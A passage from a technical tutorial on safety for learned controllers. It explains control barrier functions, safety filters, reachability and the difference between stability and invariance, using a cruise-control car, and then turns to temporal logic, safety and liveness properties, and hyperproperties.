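As long as h ≥ 0, the right-hand side is at least −b, so the brakes can always comply. The set h ≥ 0 is therefore control invariant. It is also the largest set with that property inside the constraint set, because from any state with h < 0 even full braking ends in a crash. (At h = 0 the cars would end up bumper to bumper at equal speeds. A designer who wants more room can subtract a fixed margin from h.)

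In 2016, Ames and colleagues applied the same formula to sideways motion, to keep a car in its lane. The car must stay within 0.9 metres of the lane's centre and accelerate sideways at no more than 0.3 g. Their h is the distance left to the edge the car is drifting towards, minus the distance it needs to stop drifting.

### The safety filter

A barrier function can protect a machine from its own learned controller. At each control step the network proposes an action, and a *safety filter* solves a small optimisation problem:

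minimise (a − proposed a)²

subject to h' ≥ −α(h) and the limits on a.

If the proposal satisfies the constraints, the filter passes it through unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the nearest action that satisfies them. For the car, the filter outputs the smaller of the proposal and the bound above, provided that the proposal is within what the engine and brakes can deliver.

The table shows this for b = 2, a closing speed of 6 metres per second and the learned rule 0.16e + 0.16v. Accelerations are in metres per second squared.

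| Gap | h | Learned rule's proposal | Largest a allowed, γ = 0.5 | Largest a allowed, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 11 m | 1.44 | −0.17 | 1.67 |
| 12 m | 3 m | 0.16 | −1.50 | −1.00 |
| 9 m | 0 m | −0.32 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| 8 m | −1 m | −0.48 | −2.17 | −2.33 |

At 20 metres the rule proposes speeding up, since the gap is 15 metres too long. The filter with γ = 1 allows this, while the one with γ = 0.5 brakes slightly instead. At 9 metres both brake fully. In the last row both would need more braking than is available, as expected for a state from which braking can no longer keep the system safe.

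The filter uses no information about how the network arrived at its proposal. The proof covers h, the brakes and the equations of motion, so a designer can retrain or replace the network without redoing the proof. This makes filters attractive for learned controllers, whose internals are hard to analyse. However, the guarantee is only as reliable as the model used to compute h'.

When the action enters the equations linearly, the optimisation is a quadratic program, a type that computers solve very fast. Ames and colleagues cite walking robots and scale-model cars that ran controllers of this form between 200 and 1,000 times a second. Computers do act in steps, though, and a condition on the instantaneous rate h' says nothing about what happens between them. Schoellig and colleagues give a version for discrete time,

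h(next state) − h(present state) ≥ −α(h(present state)),

with α(r) never larger than r. The next value of h then can't be negative if the present one isn't. The price is that the optimisation may no longer be convex.

### Three ways to represent the safe set

Unlike the car, which has two state variables and a formula for its safe set, most machines have more variables and no formula. Engineers then choose between three representations of the set, which differ mainly in when the computing happens.

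*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes the largest safe set directly. It starts from a function ℓ that measures how far a state is from violating the constraint, and defines the value of a state as the worst ℓ that will occur on the trajectory if the controller acts as well as possible. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) writes this as

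V(x) = max over controls of (min over time of ℓ).

States with positive V are safe, and a violation is unavoidable from states with negative V. For the car, ℓ is the gap and the best control is full braking, so V is gap − v²/(2b), the same as the barrier function above.

When there is no formula for V, software computes it on a grid, working backwards from the states that violate the constraint. The method's main weakness is that the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 grid values per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion.

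A controller that always takes the best action according to V never lets V fall. In the car, that would mean braking fully whenever the gap shrinks, so engineers usually let the filter intervene only near the boundary. Newer *control barrier-value functions* define V so that the margin may shrink while it is large, much as α allows.

The second representation is a barrier function. It needs no grid, and once someone has found it, each control step involves solving only a one-step optimisation problem. The set it describes is usually smaller than the largest safe set, so the filter sometimes intervenes unnecessarily.

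A *predictive safety filter* plans ahead at each step, so it doesn't need an explicit description of the large safe set. It searches for a finite plan that starts with an action close to the proposed one, satisfies the constraints throughout and ends in a small *terminal set* already known to be invariant. The filter applies the plan's first action and then plans again. If it finds no better plan, it can follow the rest of the old one and then use the simple controller that keeps the state in the terminal set. So if a plan exists at the first step, one exists at every later step.

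For the car, the terminal set can be all states with a positive gap that isn't shrinking, where holding the present speed is enough to stay safe. From a 20-metre gap, closing at 6 metres per second, full braking brings the car into this set in three seconds and uses 9 metres of the gap. A filter that plans only two seconds ahead would find no plan, because the car would still be closing at 2 metres per second, so it would treat a safe state as unsafe. A longer horizon enlarges the set of states that the filter can certify but requires more computation at every step. Model predictive shielding is a variant that needs less computation because it simulates one fixed backup controller and checks the result instead of optimising a plan.

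The comparison below follows Schoellig and colleagues.

| | Work before operation | Work at each step | Size of the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton–Jacobi | value function on a grid, exponential in the number of variables | evaluate a stored function | largest, up to grid error |
| Barrier function | find a valid h | one-step optimisation | usually smaller |
| Predictive filter | find a small terminal set | optimise a whole plan | grows with the horizon |

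### Finding a barrier when the brakes are limited

Critics of barrier functions object that the theory assumes a valid h is already available. The filter is easy to build from a valid h, but finding one is hard. Researchers in the field largely agree. Mestres and Cortés call the construction "often challenging", and Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, describe invariance constraints as cumbersome to compute from models.

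When a candidate CBF turns out to be invalid, the reason is usually that the inputs are limited. In their first cruise controller, Ames and colleagues wanted the distance to the leader, in metres, to be at least 1.8 times the follower's speed in metres per second, so they used h = distance − 1.8 × speed. This is a valid CBF if braking is unlimited. But on the boundary of the set, a car closing at 8 metres per second has to brake at 4.4 metres per second squared to stay inside, and a comfort limit of a quarter g allows only about 2.45. Their simulated car kept its distance but exceeded the comfort limits. If the filter had enforced both requirements, its optimisation problem would sometimes have had no solution, and the safety guarantee would then have been lost.

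General recipes run into the same problem. When the action doesn't appear in h', as with h = gap, exponential CBFs put a condition on the second derivative instead. For the car, with both of the recipe's decay rates set to 0.5 per second, the condition is a ≤ 0.25 × gap + v. At a gap of 12 metres and a closing speed of 6 m/s, it requires braking at 3 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver, although the table above shows that the state is safe with 3 metres to spare.

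In both cases the filter fails because the brakes cannot make the chosen set invariant. The remedy is a smaller set, which Ames and colleagues worked out by hand for the cruise controller. They calculated how much the gap would shrink if the leader braked as hard as it could and the follower responded with its own maximum braking. The new filter begins braking earlier and satisfies every limit. In 2016 they left the general case as an open problem.

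Three years later, the survey by Ames and colleagues described a general construction. It starts with an evasive manoeuvre that the machine can physically perform, such as hard braking or a swerve, and defines h at each state as the smallest margin that would occur if the manoeuvre began there. Under mild smoothness conditions this h is a CBF, and the manoeuvre always satisfies the filter's constraint, so the optimisation always has a solution inside the safe set. For the car, with full braking as the manoeuvre, the construction gives the braking-distance barrier again. A poorly chosen manoeuvre makes the safe set needlessly small. If there is no formula for h, the computer has to simulate the manoeuvre and differentiate the result at every step, which takes more computation as variables are added.

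Other methods do not need a good manoeuvre. *Input-constrained* CBFs, from *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021), intersect the constraint set with further sets until limited inputs can keep the state inside the intersection. For polynomial systems, sum-of-squares software can search for h. The problem is not convex when h multiplies other unknowns, so the software alternates between groups of unknowns, fixing one group while it solves for the rest. Engineers have found barriers for lane keeping and cruise control this way. *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) describes a compromise in which the designer finds a CBF for a small region around a backup controller and uses prediction to enlarge that region. Researchers also train neural networks to serve as h, but they must then prove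 that the trained network is a valid CBF.

Massiani and colleagues also weaken the objection. If the machine already has a nominal controller, the constraint only has to rule out the actions that would lead to failure and that the nominal controller might allow. They call this subset the critical set.

These replies address the objection about infeasibility better than the one about difficulty. A backup manoeuvre or a terminal set removes infeasibility in the model by construction, but someone still has to supply it. That can be most of the work for a machine with dozens of state variables and no obvious way to stop safely, such as an aircraft in flight. Kushwaha and Biron still list feasibility among the open problems for barrier methods in reinforcement learning, along with deadlock, in which the filter keeps a machine safe by preventing it from making progress. For example, a robot whose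 goal lies directly behind a wall may propose "forward" at every step, and a filter that changes each proposal as little as possible will hold it in front of the wall indefinitely.

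## When stability gives safety, and when it does not

A machine can be certain to reach its goal and still crash on the way, so a stability proof is not by itself a proof of safety. Engineers may be tempted to treat it as one because stability proofs are more than a century old and there are good tools for them. A machine can also be safe without reaching its goal, as when a safety filter holds a robot in front of a wall.

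### The argument by its premises

To get from "the closed loop is stable" to "the closed loop is safe", one needs four premises:

1. The equilibrium is acceptable, meaning that it lies in the constraint set.
2. The system starts in the region of attraction.
3. The path back to the equilibrium stays in the constraint set.
4. The real machine behaves as the model does.

If all four premises hold, the machine never violates its constraint. Premises 3 and 4 alone are enough, since a trajectory that never leaves the constraint set is safe wherever it ends up. But premise 3 is a claim about invariance, which a stability proof does not normally include.

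*Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2020) combines these premises in one definition, called stability with a safety guarantee. The definition uses a set A where the system should settle, a set W of starting states and a set U of unsafe states. A must be asymptotically stable, W must lie in its region of attraction, and no trajectory from W may ever enter U. All of this must hold under every disturbance up to a stated size, which is a limited form of premise 4. The difference between stability and safety lies in the first three premises, since the fourth matters for a proof of any property of a machine.

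Premise 1 is needed because stability describes motion near a point, whether or not that point is safe. If the following car's camera overestimated every gap by six metres, the equilibrium would be a gap of −1 metre, meaning the two cars would overlap. The equations measured from this new equilibrium would be unchanged, so the loop would still be exponentially stable, with the same rate of decay and the same Lyapunov function shifted by six metres. Because every trajectory would converge to this equilibrium, the car would crash from every starting state.

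Designers usually choose the equilibrium themselves, so they can check premise 1 easily unless a sensor or a learned component moves it. Premise 2 is harder to check, because a local proof of asymptotic stability doesn't give the size of the region of attraction. A proof of global asymptotic stability establishes premise 2 within the model. The car's equations have such a proof but still fail premise 3.

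### The path back

Lyapunov stability establishes premise 3 only for small errors. Every crash state is at a distance of at least 5 from the car's equilibrium, so we can set ε = 5. The corresponding δ is 0.4 × 5 = 2, so every start at a distance of less than 2 is safe.

Suppose the car starts 10 metres too far back, at a gap of 15 metres with matched speeds. The learned rule accelerates it, and after three and a half seconds it is closing at 3 metres per second. It reaches the correct gap of 5 metres after four and a half seconds, still closing at 2.8 metres per second, but the rule is then braking at only 0.45 metres per second squared. The cars touch after about 7.2 seconds. Because the equations don't model the collision, the calculated error continues to e = −5.27 metres at eight seconds before returning towards zero.

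This happens even though the loop is globally exponentially stable. The bound from the Lyapunov analysis, 2.5e^(−0.06t) times the starting distance, is also correct, but at eight seconds it still allows a distance of up to 15. The brakes, which can deliver 2 metres per second squared, were strong enough for the car to stop closing in with 3 metres to spare, even if it had waited until the gap was 5 metres before braking.

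The car overshoots because it oscillates, and an engineer who saw that the loop was lightly damped would expect trouble. Stable systems can also stray far without oscillating at all. Consider

x₁' = −x₁ + 100x₂,

x₂' = −2x₂.

Each variable decays on its own, but x₂ also feeds into x₁ with a coefficient of 100. From x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the solution is x₁ = 100(e^(−t) − e^(−2t)). The state grows from size 1 to size 25 by about t = 0.7 and takes until about t = 4.6 to return to size 1. If the coefficient is k instead of 100, the peak is k/4, but the decay rates are still 1 and 2. The decay rates alone therefore don't limit the overshoot.

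Mathematicians call the matrices of such systems non-normal. *Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series* (2026) analyzes the equivalent system in discrete time. That system is stable no matter how strong the coupling is, and its peak comes later when the two decay rates are close together.

Apkarian and Noll (2019), in *Optimizing the Kreiss constant*, study the largest factor by which any starting error can grow before it dies out, which they call the transient growth. In the example above it is about 25. The Kreiss constant K bounds it on both sides:

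K ≤ transient growth ≤ 2.718 × n × K,

where n is the number of state variables. For the example, K is about 17, which puts the growth between 17 and 93. Apkarian and Noll also computed K for a family of stable test matrices. It was 1.2 with ten state variables and 135 with fifty. With fifty variables, then, some error of size 1 grows to at least 135 before it decays, even though the system is exponentially stable.

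In a nonlinear machine, a large transient can also undermine premise 2. Even if the linear approximation near the equilibrium is well damped, it may amplify a small disturbance until the nonlinear terms dominate. The machine may then become unstable or oscillate permanently. Apkarian and Noll note that this problem is well known in fluid dynamics. They choose the feedback so that K itself is small. Finding the best such controller is computationally intractable in general, so they use a heuristic and then check the result exactly.

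The mistaken inference from stability to invariance also appears in research on safe learning. In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) let a reinforcement-learning agent fly a simulated quadcopter by choosing among precomputed sets of gains, the multipliers in the control rule. Each set stabilises the quadcopter, which is meant to let the agent explore freely. At one point they define the safe set as all states whose total tracking error is below some δ, and infer that it is invariant because the errors are asymptotically stable under every choice of gains.

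That inference fails, and no choice of gains in their model would make it valid. The tracking error includes a position error and a velocity error, and the velocity error is the rate at which the position error changes, whatever the controller does. Suppose the quadcopter is almost δ out of position and drifting slightly further out, with no other error. Its total error is growing at that instant, so it can leave the set.

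A few lines earlier, Tsai and colleagues use a better argument, based on a level set of a Lyapunov function. But each set of gains has its own Lyapunov function, so the argument covers an agent that switches between gains only if one level set is invariant under all of them. In their simulations, none of the four policies, including one that chose gains at random, left the prescribed limits in 40 flights each. The design may well be safe, but the stability of each controller doesn't prove it.

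### Safe without settling

Invariance doesn't imply stability either. The follower with acceleration 0.16e ignores relative speed. If it starts 4 metres too far back with matched speeds, the gap swings between 9 metres and 1 metre forever, but the cars never touch.

That loop is at least Lyapunov stable, since small errors stay small. A loop can be safe without even that much. Suppose the network has instead learned the rule

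own acceleration = 0.16e − 0.16(1 − e²)v.

Within a metre of the correct gap, the bracketed term is positive, and the car responds to relative speed in the wrong direction, easing off when the gap is already opening. Tiny errors therefore grow, so the equilibrium is unstable. More than a metre away, the term is negative and the car responds correctly.

Apart from a change of scale, these are the equations of the van der Pol oscillator. Every trajectory except the one that rests at the equilibrium approaches the same closed cycle, on which this car's gap swings between about 3 and 7 metres once every 16 seconds. Trajectories can't cross each other, so one that starts inside the cycle stays inside. The cycle and its interior therefore form an invariant set, and all of it is free of collisions. An engineer who tested only the stability of the equilibrium would reject this controller, even though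 the car would not crash from any state in that set. Rejecting it might still be the right decision, because the swinging gap would make the ride uncomfortable.

### Level sets as safe sets

A Lyapunov function can identify starting states from which a system stays safe, which a statement of stability alone does not. The car's energy function, V = 0.08e² + 0.5v², never rises along a trajectory. Every crash state has e ≤ −5, so V is at least 0.08 × 25 = 2 there. A car that starts with V < 2 can never reach a crash state. By LaSalle's principle, it also converges to the correct gap, so premises 2 and 3 both hold for any start in the set V < 2.

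The same method works for any Lyapunov function V. If c is the smallest value that V takes on the unsafe states, the level set V < c can serve as the safe set, provided that V doesn't rise anywhere in it. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses a discrete-time version. If V falls at every step from every state in a level set except the equilibrium, trajectories that start in the set stay in it and converge to the equilibrium.

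For the car, this proves safety for only some of the safe starting states. If the speeds start out matched, V < 2 means that e is less than 5 metres. The true limit is about 9.5 metres, because the car's first swing towards the leader carries it to 53 per cent of its starting error on the other side. When unmatched speeds are included, the level set covers only about a third of the area of the safe states in the plane of e and v.

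*A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) shows that, for a fixed closed loop, the largest invariant subset of the constraint set contains every safe set that a correct certificate can produce. No correct certificate could therefore push the limit beyond 9.5 metres, though that is still well above 5 metres.

Some of the gap arises because the level-set argument leaves out friction. It uses only the fact that V doesn't rise, but a car that starts at 9.5 metres loses 72 per cent of its energy by its closest approach, as V falls from 7.2 to 2.

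A quadratic V has the same value at (e, v) and (−e, −v), so its elliptical level sets are symmetric, while the constraint is one-sided. If a level set contains a car that is 6 metres too far back, it also contains one that is 6 metres too close and has already crashed. No quadratic Lyapunov function can therefore certify a start with matched speeds more than 5 metres too far back. The two functions that gave strictly negative derivatives for the car are better than the energy at proving convergence, but their level sets fit the constraint slightly worse, with limits of 4.9 and 4.7 metres.

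A more lopsided V could do better, and Meng and colleagues proved that a suitable one always exists. In their theorem, A is closed and bounded, U is closed, and the two don't overlap. The loop then has stability with a safety guarantee if and only if there is a smooth function V, defined on an open set D that contains A and W and avoids U, with these properties:

- V is zero on A and positive elsewhere in D,
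- V rises without limit towards the edge of D, and at infinity if D extends that far,
- V' ≤ −V throughout D, under every allowed disturbance.

D can be the set of all states from which the loop both converges and stays safe. For the car, some Lyapunov function therefore certifies every start up to the true limit of 9.5 metres. The conservatism comes from the particular V, not from Lyapunov's method. However, Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem, like the classical converse theorems, doesn't show how to find a better function.

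Level sets have another drawback when an engineer uses them to restrict a controller's choices. Every smaller level set becomes invariant too, as with the original barrier certificates, and Ames and colleagues call this overly restrictive in their survey.

### One invariant set or infinitely many

Lyapunov stability can be expressed in terms of invariant sets. By a lemma in *Singularities of Transition Processes in Dynamical Systems*, a closed invariant set, such as a single equilibrium, is Lyapunov stable if and only if it has arbitrarily small closed invariant neighbourhoods.

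An equilibrium is stable exactly when, for every ε > 0, it has an invariant neighbourhood that lies within ε of it. If the equilibrium is stable, then for any ε there is a δ such that every trajectory starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it. The states these trajectories visit form a neighbourhood of the equilibrium that lies within ε of it. This neighbourhood is invariant because a trajectory continued from any of its states visits only states already in the set. Conversely, if an invariant neighbourhood lies within ε of the equilibrium, it contains a ball of some radius δ around the equilibrium. Trajectories that start in this ball never leave the neighbourhood, so they stay within ε of the equilibrium.

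Both guarantees therefore depend on invariant sets. Stability requires infinitely many, shrinking to a point that the closed loop determines, while safety requires only one that contains the starting states and fits inside the constraint set the designer specifies.

Each example fails one of these requirements. The car has a family of nested invariant ellipses around its equilibrium, but every invariant set that contains the start at e = 10 also contains a crash state. The van der Pol car has a safe invariant set of useful size, but its equilibrium has no arbitrarily small invariant neighbourhoods.

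### Making the safe set attractive

A proof of invariance covers only trajectories that start inside the set. Under x' = −x + x³, the interval from −1 to 1 is invariant because both endpoints are equilibria. But a state that starts at 1.01 goes to infinity in about two units of time. If a gust of wind or a rounding error moves the state from 1 to 1.01, the guarantee no longer applies and the state does not return to the interval.

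An engineer would prefer a safe set that the state returns to. Asymptotic stability extends from points to sets if we replace the distance to the equilibrium with the distance to the nearest state in the set. Trajectories that start near the set must stay near it and converge to it. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, point out that such a set must be invariant. A trajectory that starts inside the set is at distance zero, and under the definition its distance must stay zero.

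Barrier functions can provide this stronger property, as Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, showed. They impose the usual condition, h' ≥ −α(h), on an open region that includes the safe set and some space around it, which forces h to rise outside the set. Now define a new function:

V = 0 inside the safe set,

V = −h outside it.

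V is positive outside the set and falls along every trajectory there, so it is a Lyapunov function for the set as a whole. The set is then asymptotically stable, provided that it is closed and bounded or that trajectories exist for all time. The interval from −1 to 1 does not meet the requirement that V fall outside the set. With h = 1 − x², the rate of change is h' = 2x²h, which is negative outside the interval, so the state moves further away.

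*High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) extends the result to barriers whose first derivative doesn't contain the action, such as h = gap.

However, the machine must be physically able to satisfy the condition outside the set. A car using the braking-distance barrier, h = gap − v²/(2b), can't, because even full braking only keeps h constant while the car is closing the gap.

An engineer can solve this by holding some braking in reserve. Suppose the brakes can deliver 2 metres per second squared but the designer computes h with b = 1.5. At a closing speed of 6 metres per second, the safe set then begins at a gap of 12 metres instead of 9. A car at 11 metres is outside the set, but full braking makes h rise, at first by 2 metres per second. The car is back inside after about half a second.

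*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) does much the same for linear systems in general. The designer first computes a set that the available actions can keep invariant even under an artificial disturbance. The designer then shrinks this set slightly, and the control effort reserved for the disturbance is available to pull the state back into the smaller set. As with the car, the drawbacks are a smaller certified set and a filter that restricts the machine more.

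### What different researchers call safe

Berkenkamp and colleagues define safety through stability. They count leaving the region of attraction as a failure, which their learning agent must never cause while it explores. This suits their test case, a simulated pendulum that has to stay upright, because a pendulum that can't recover falls over. But the following car's region of attraction is the whole plane, including crash states, so hitting its leader after 7.2 seconds doesn't count as a failure under this definition. Defining safety as recoverability works only when failing to recover is the one thing that can go wrong.

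Researchers who work on barrier functions and safety filters usually define safety as invariance. Ames and colleagues call a closed loop safe with respect to a set if the set is forward invariant. Nanayakkara and colleagues do the same, and add that asymptotic stability of the set is often desirable in practice. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to safety filters, calls a state safe if it lies in a forward invariant subset of the constraint set. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation, also uses invariance, but its distance measure includes a physical margin, so a robot on the boundary of the constraint set has used up its margin but has not yet hit anything.

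Other researchers, such as Kushwaha and Biron, take safe reinforcement learning to mean that the system is stable under the learned policy and also satisfies its constraints, during training as well as in use. Angela Schoellig, who co-wrote the 2017 paper with Berkenkamp, is first author of the 2026 tutorial on learning-based control, which treats stability and constraint satisfaction as separate properties of the closed loop. Keeping them separate is clearer, because an engineer can then correctly describe the car that starts at e = 10 as stable but unsafe.

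In *Lyapunov–Barrier Duality*, Seigo Sasaki objects to separating stability and invariance too sharply. Sasaki says Lyapunov was always concerned with regions, namely level sets that confine the motion and shrink as it proceeds. After 2000, powerful optimisation software encouraged engineers to check inequalities point by point and neglect the shape of the region those inequalities described. Sasaki recommends designing both an inner region that contracts, using a Lyapunov function, and an outer boundary that the state never crosses, using a barrier function.

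Sasaki offers this as a synthesis, with no new theorems. Existing theorems support much of it, since stability is equivalent to a family of invariant sets and −h can serve as a Lyapunov function outside the safe set. Sasaki also warns that designs that use only barriers may keep a machine safe without ever bringing it to its goal, and that they leave the designer to specify the safe set, whereas a Lyapunov analysis produces a region. But as the car's level sets show, that region may fit the constraint badly.

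The table lists which of these properties imply which, within a model that is exactly right.

| If this holds | does this follow? | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The equilibrium is Lyapunov stable and lies in the constraint set with some room around it | Some region around it is safe | Yes, but its size is unknown |
| The equilibrium is globally exponentially stable | Every start in the constraint set is safe | No: the car from e = 10 with matched speeds |
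| Every trajectory converges to the equilibrium | Small errors stay small | No: Vinograd's system |
| V' ≤ 0 throughout a bounded level set that lies in the constraint set | Every start in the level set is safe | Yes |
| A set is invariant | The state settles down | No: the follower that ignores relative speed |
| A set is invariant | It contains a stable equilibrium | No: the van der Pol car |
| A set is invariant | The state returns if something pushes it out | No: the interval from −1 to 1 under x' = −x + x³ |
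| A closed set is asymptotically stable | The set is invariant | Yes |
| A closed set is asymptotically stable | The state converges to a single point | No: the van der Pol cycle and its interior |
| The barrier condition holds on an open region around a closed and bounded set | The set is asymptotically stable | Yes |

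## What temporal logic adds, and the logical form of stability

Writing stability and invariance in temporal logic shows that they differ in logical form as well as in content. The philosopher Arthur Prior devised this formal language in the 1960s. *Robustness Analysis and Behavior Discrimination in Enzymatic Reaction Networks* describes how computer scientists later adopted it for systems that interact with their surroundings indefinitely.

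### Always, eventually and until

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought to computer science in 1977, adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if". Each describes the rest of a trajectory from the present moment:

- *always* φ: φ holds now and at every later time,
- *eventually* φ: φ holds now or at some later time,
- φ *until* ψ: ψ holds now or at some later time, and φ holds at every moment before that.

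The operators can be nested. "Eventually always φ" means that φ holds forever from some moment on. "Always eventually φ" means only that φ keeps recurring, possibly with gaps.

Two requirements for the following car are

always (gap > 0),

eventually always (|e| ≤ 0.5).

The first is an invariance requirement, which means the trajectory never leaves the constraint set. The second is *region stability*, which means the gap error eventually comes within half a metre of zero and stays there. Control theorists call the combination a *reach-avoid-stay* requirement.

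The run that starts at e = 10 with matched speeds violates the first requirement, because the cars touch after 7.2 seconds. If we ignore the collision and let the equations continue, the run satisfies the second, since |e| stays below 0.5 from about 34 seconds on. Without the word "always", the second requirement would be only "eventually |e| ≤ 0.5", which the run satisfies after 4.3 seconds, as the car first swings through the correct gap. The car crosses the half-metre band four times before it stays there.

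Unlike stability and invariance of the car's two-variable state, temporal logic also covers order and timing. The earlier rule for gaps below 3 metres becomes

always (if gap < 3, then within 10 seconds gap ≥ 4),

always (if gap < 3, then own acceleration ≤ 0 until v > 0).

The first is a *response* requirement with a deadline, and the second specifies the order of events. The run from e = 10 satisfies both if we again ignore the collision. The gap falls below 3 metres at 5.3 seconds and is back to 4 metres at 11.9 seconds, and the car brakes until the gap starts to open. But the calculated gap is negative for part of that time, so an engineer who wrote only these two requirements would have approved a run in which the car crashes.

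### Deadlines and margins

The "within 10 seconds" above comes from *signal temporal logic* (STL), which attaches time intervals to the operators and applies them to real-valued signals. *Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems using Hyperproperties* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must remain in one region for at least two minutes and then reach another within three minutes.

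STL also gives each requirement a numerical margin, usually called its robustness. The margin of "gap > 0" at a given instant is the gap itself. For "always", the margin is the smallest value over the interval, and for "eventually" it is the largest. For two requirements joined by "and", it is the smaller of their margins. A run satisfies the requirement if the margin is positive and violates it if the margin is negative. On the run from e = 10, the gap reaches its minimum of −0.27 metres after eight seconds, so that is the margin of "always gap > 0".

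Now suppose the car must settle within 20 seconds, meaning |e| ≤ 0.5 at all times from 20 seconds on. At 24 seconds the car is still 1.46 metres too close, so the margin is 0.5 − 1.46 = −0.96 metres and the requirement fails. If the deadline is 35 seconds instead, the largest error from then on is 0.41 metres, so the requirement holds with a margin of 0.09 metres.

The margin shows which of two passing runs came closer to failing, so a search algorithm can use it to look for bad runs. Zhao and colleagues' planner minimises the margin to find counterexamples. The margin also shows how fragile a verdict is. POSTECH's *SMT-Based Model Checking for Signal Temporal Logic* moves from true-or-false checking to robust checking because a small perturbation of the signals can make a system violate a verified property.

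However, the margin can be misleading. The car misses its 20-second deadline by 14 seconds, but the margin for this miss is 0.96 metres. If a requirement concerns both gap and speed, the margin is the smaller of a distance in metres and a speed in metres per second, so it depends on the choice of units.

### What a finite record can refute

*Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical "ghost monitor" that watches a run one observation at a time and tracks which verdicts are still possible. A requirement is a *safety property* if the monitor can reject every violating run after finitely many observations. It is a *liveness property* if the monitor can never reject a run, because every finite record has some continuation that satisfies the requirement. Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction in 1977, and Bowen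 Alpern and Fred Schneider gave it a general mathematical form in 1985.

"Always gap > 0" is a safety property, because a crash appears in the record at a definite time. "Eventually always |e| ≤ 0.5" is a liveness property, because no finite record can refute it. A test car that is still oscillating after an hour may settle later. A finite record cannot confirm the requirement either, since a car that has kept the correct gap for an hour may still leave it.

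Engineers can therefore observe a broken invariant but not a failure to converge. For this reason, *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) describes safety as easy to monitor and liveness as hard. A deadline removes the difficulty by replacing eventual convergence with a safety property, such as "from 20 seconds on, |e| ≤ 0.5". On the run from e = 10, a monitor would report the violation at about 21 seconds.

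These definitions assume that the monitor has no model of the system, so every continuation counts as possible. A monitor that uses a model can rule out some continuations. For example, under x' = −x + x³, a single reading of 1.01 shows that the state will never return to zero. But that is a proof about the model, and it applies to the real system only if the model is accurate.

"Safety" is also a technical term here, and a safety property need not have to do with preventing harm. One example from Henzinger and colleagues is that a program never makes a second request before the first has been granted. Conversely, "the reactor eventually shuts down" is a liveness property, although people's lives may depend on it.

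Alpern and Schneider proved that every requirement on individual runs is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. In the reach-avoid-stay requirement, the two parts are already separate. Boker and colleagues note that safety is proved with invariants, while liveness needs more complex tools such as ranking functions. A ranking function is a quantity that falls as a program runs and cannot fall forever, so the program must eventually finish. Similarly, a Lyapunov function with a strictly negative derivative outside a neighbourhood of the equilibrium can show that a trajectory eventually reaches that neighbourhood. Since its sublevel sets are also invariant, one function can help prove both parts.

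### Why one trajectory cannot be stable or unstable

Alpern and Schneider's theorem does not apply to Lyapunov stability, because stability is not a requirement on individual trajectories. If it were, there would be some requirement R such that a collection of trajectories is stable exactly when each trajectory in it satisfies R.

In the system x' = x, every trajectory goes to infinity except the one that rests at zero. The collection containing only the trajectory that starts at 0.001 is stable. For any ε, we can choose δ = 0.0005, and no trajectory in the collection starts that close to zero, so none violates the definition. This trajectory therefore satisfies R. The same argument works for every other trajectory that starts away from zero, and the one at rest is stable too. Every trajectory of x' = x therefore satisfies R, which would make the system stable, but it is unstable, so no such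 R exists.

The instability appears only when we consider together the trajectories from arbitrarily close starting points. Computer scientists call a requirement on individual runs a *trace property* and a requirement on the whole set of runs a *hyperproperty*. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) credits the notion of a hyperproperty to Clarkson and Schneider, and gives the example of a robot that must take the shortest path to its goal. The record of one trip shows whether the robot arrived, but not whether a shorter trip was possible. Finkbeiner's *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* also classes requirements about robustness and information flow as hyperproperties. Zhao and colleagues study an information-flow requirement that a robot not reveal too early which of three targets it is heading for. Whether a route reveals the target depends on the other routes the robot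 might be taking.

The distinction between safety and liveness carries over to hyperproperties. According to *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (2022), a hyperproperty is *hypersafety* if finitely many finite records are enough to expose any violation. Lyapunov stability is not hypersafety, because any finite set of test runs that start away from the equilibrium has a closest starting point, and the δ in the definition could be smaller than that distance. Test records alone therefore cannot refute Lyapunov stability, even if every run diverges. An engineer who watches such runs will rightly conclude that the system is unstable, but only by using knowledge of the dynamics. One run can, however, refute a claim with specific bounds, such as "every start within 0.4 of the equilibrium stays within 1 of it".

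Nguyen and colleagues (2017) created HyperSTL, which extends STL with the quantifiers "for every trace" and "for some trace", and explored using it for stability as well as security. As Tan and Platzer describe it, the stability formula compares a trace of the system with two constant traces, which apparently stand for ε and δ.

These quantifiers make the computations harder. If a formula uses only "for some trace", Zhao and colleagues can plan for several copies of the system as if they were one larger system. When "for some trace" and "for every trace" alternate, their algorithm proposes some traces, searches for a counterexample, adds it to a list and tries again. Each further alternation adds another such loop inside the first. The definition of stability alternates twice, from ε to δ and from δ to the starting states.

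### Quantifiers over numbers and starting states

Tan and Platzer use *differential dynamic logic*, which has quantifiers over numbers and states as well as operators for time. In this logic, [x' = f(x)] means "always along the solution from the present state", and ⟨x' = f(x)⟩ means "at some time along it". With ‖x‖ for the distance from the equilibrium, their formula for Lyapunov stability is

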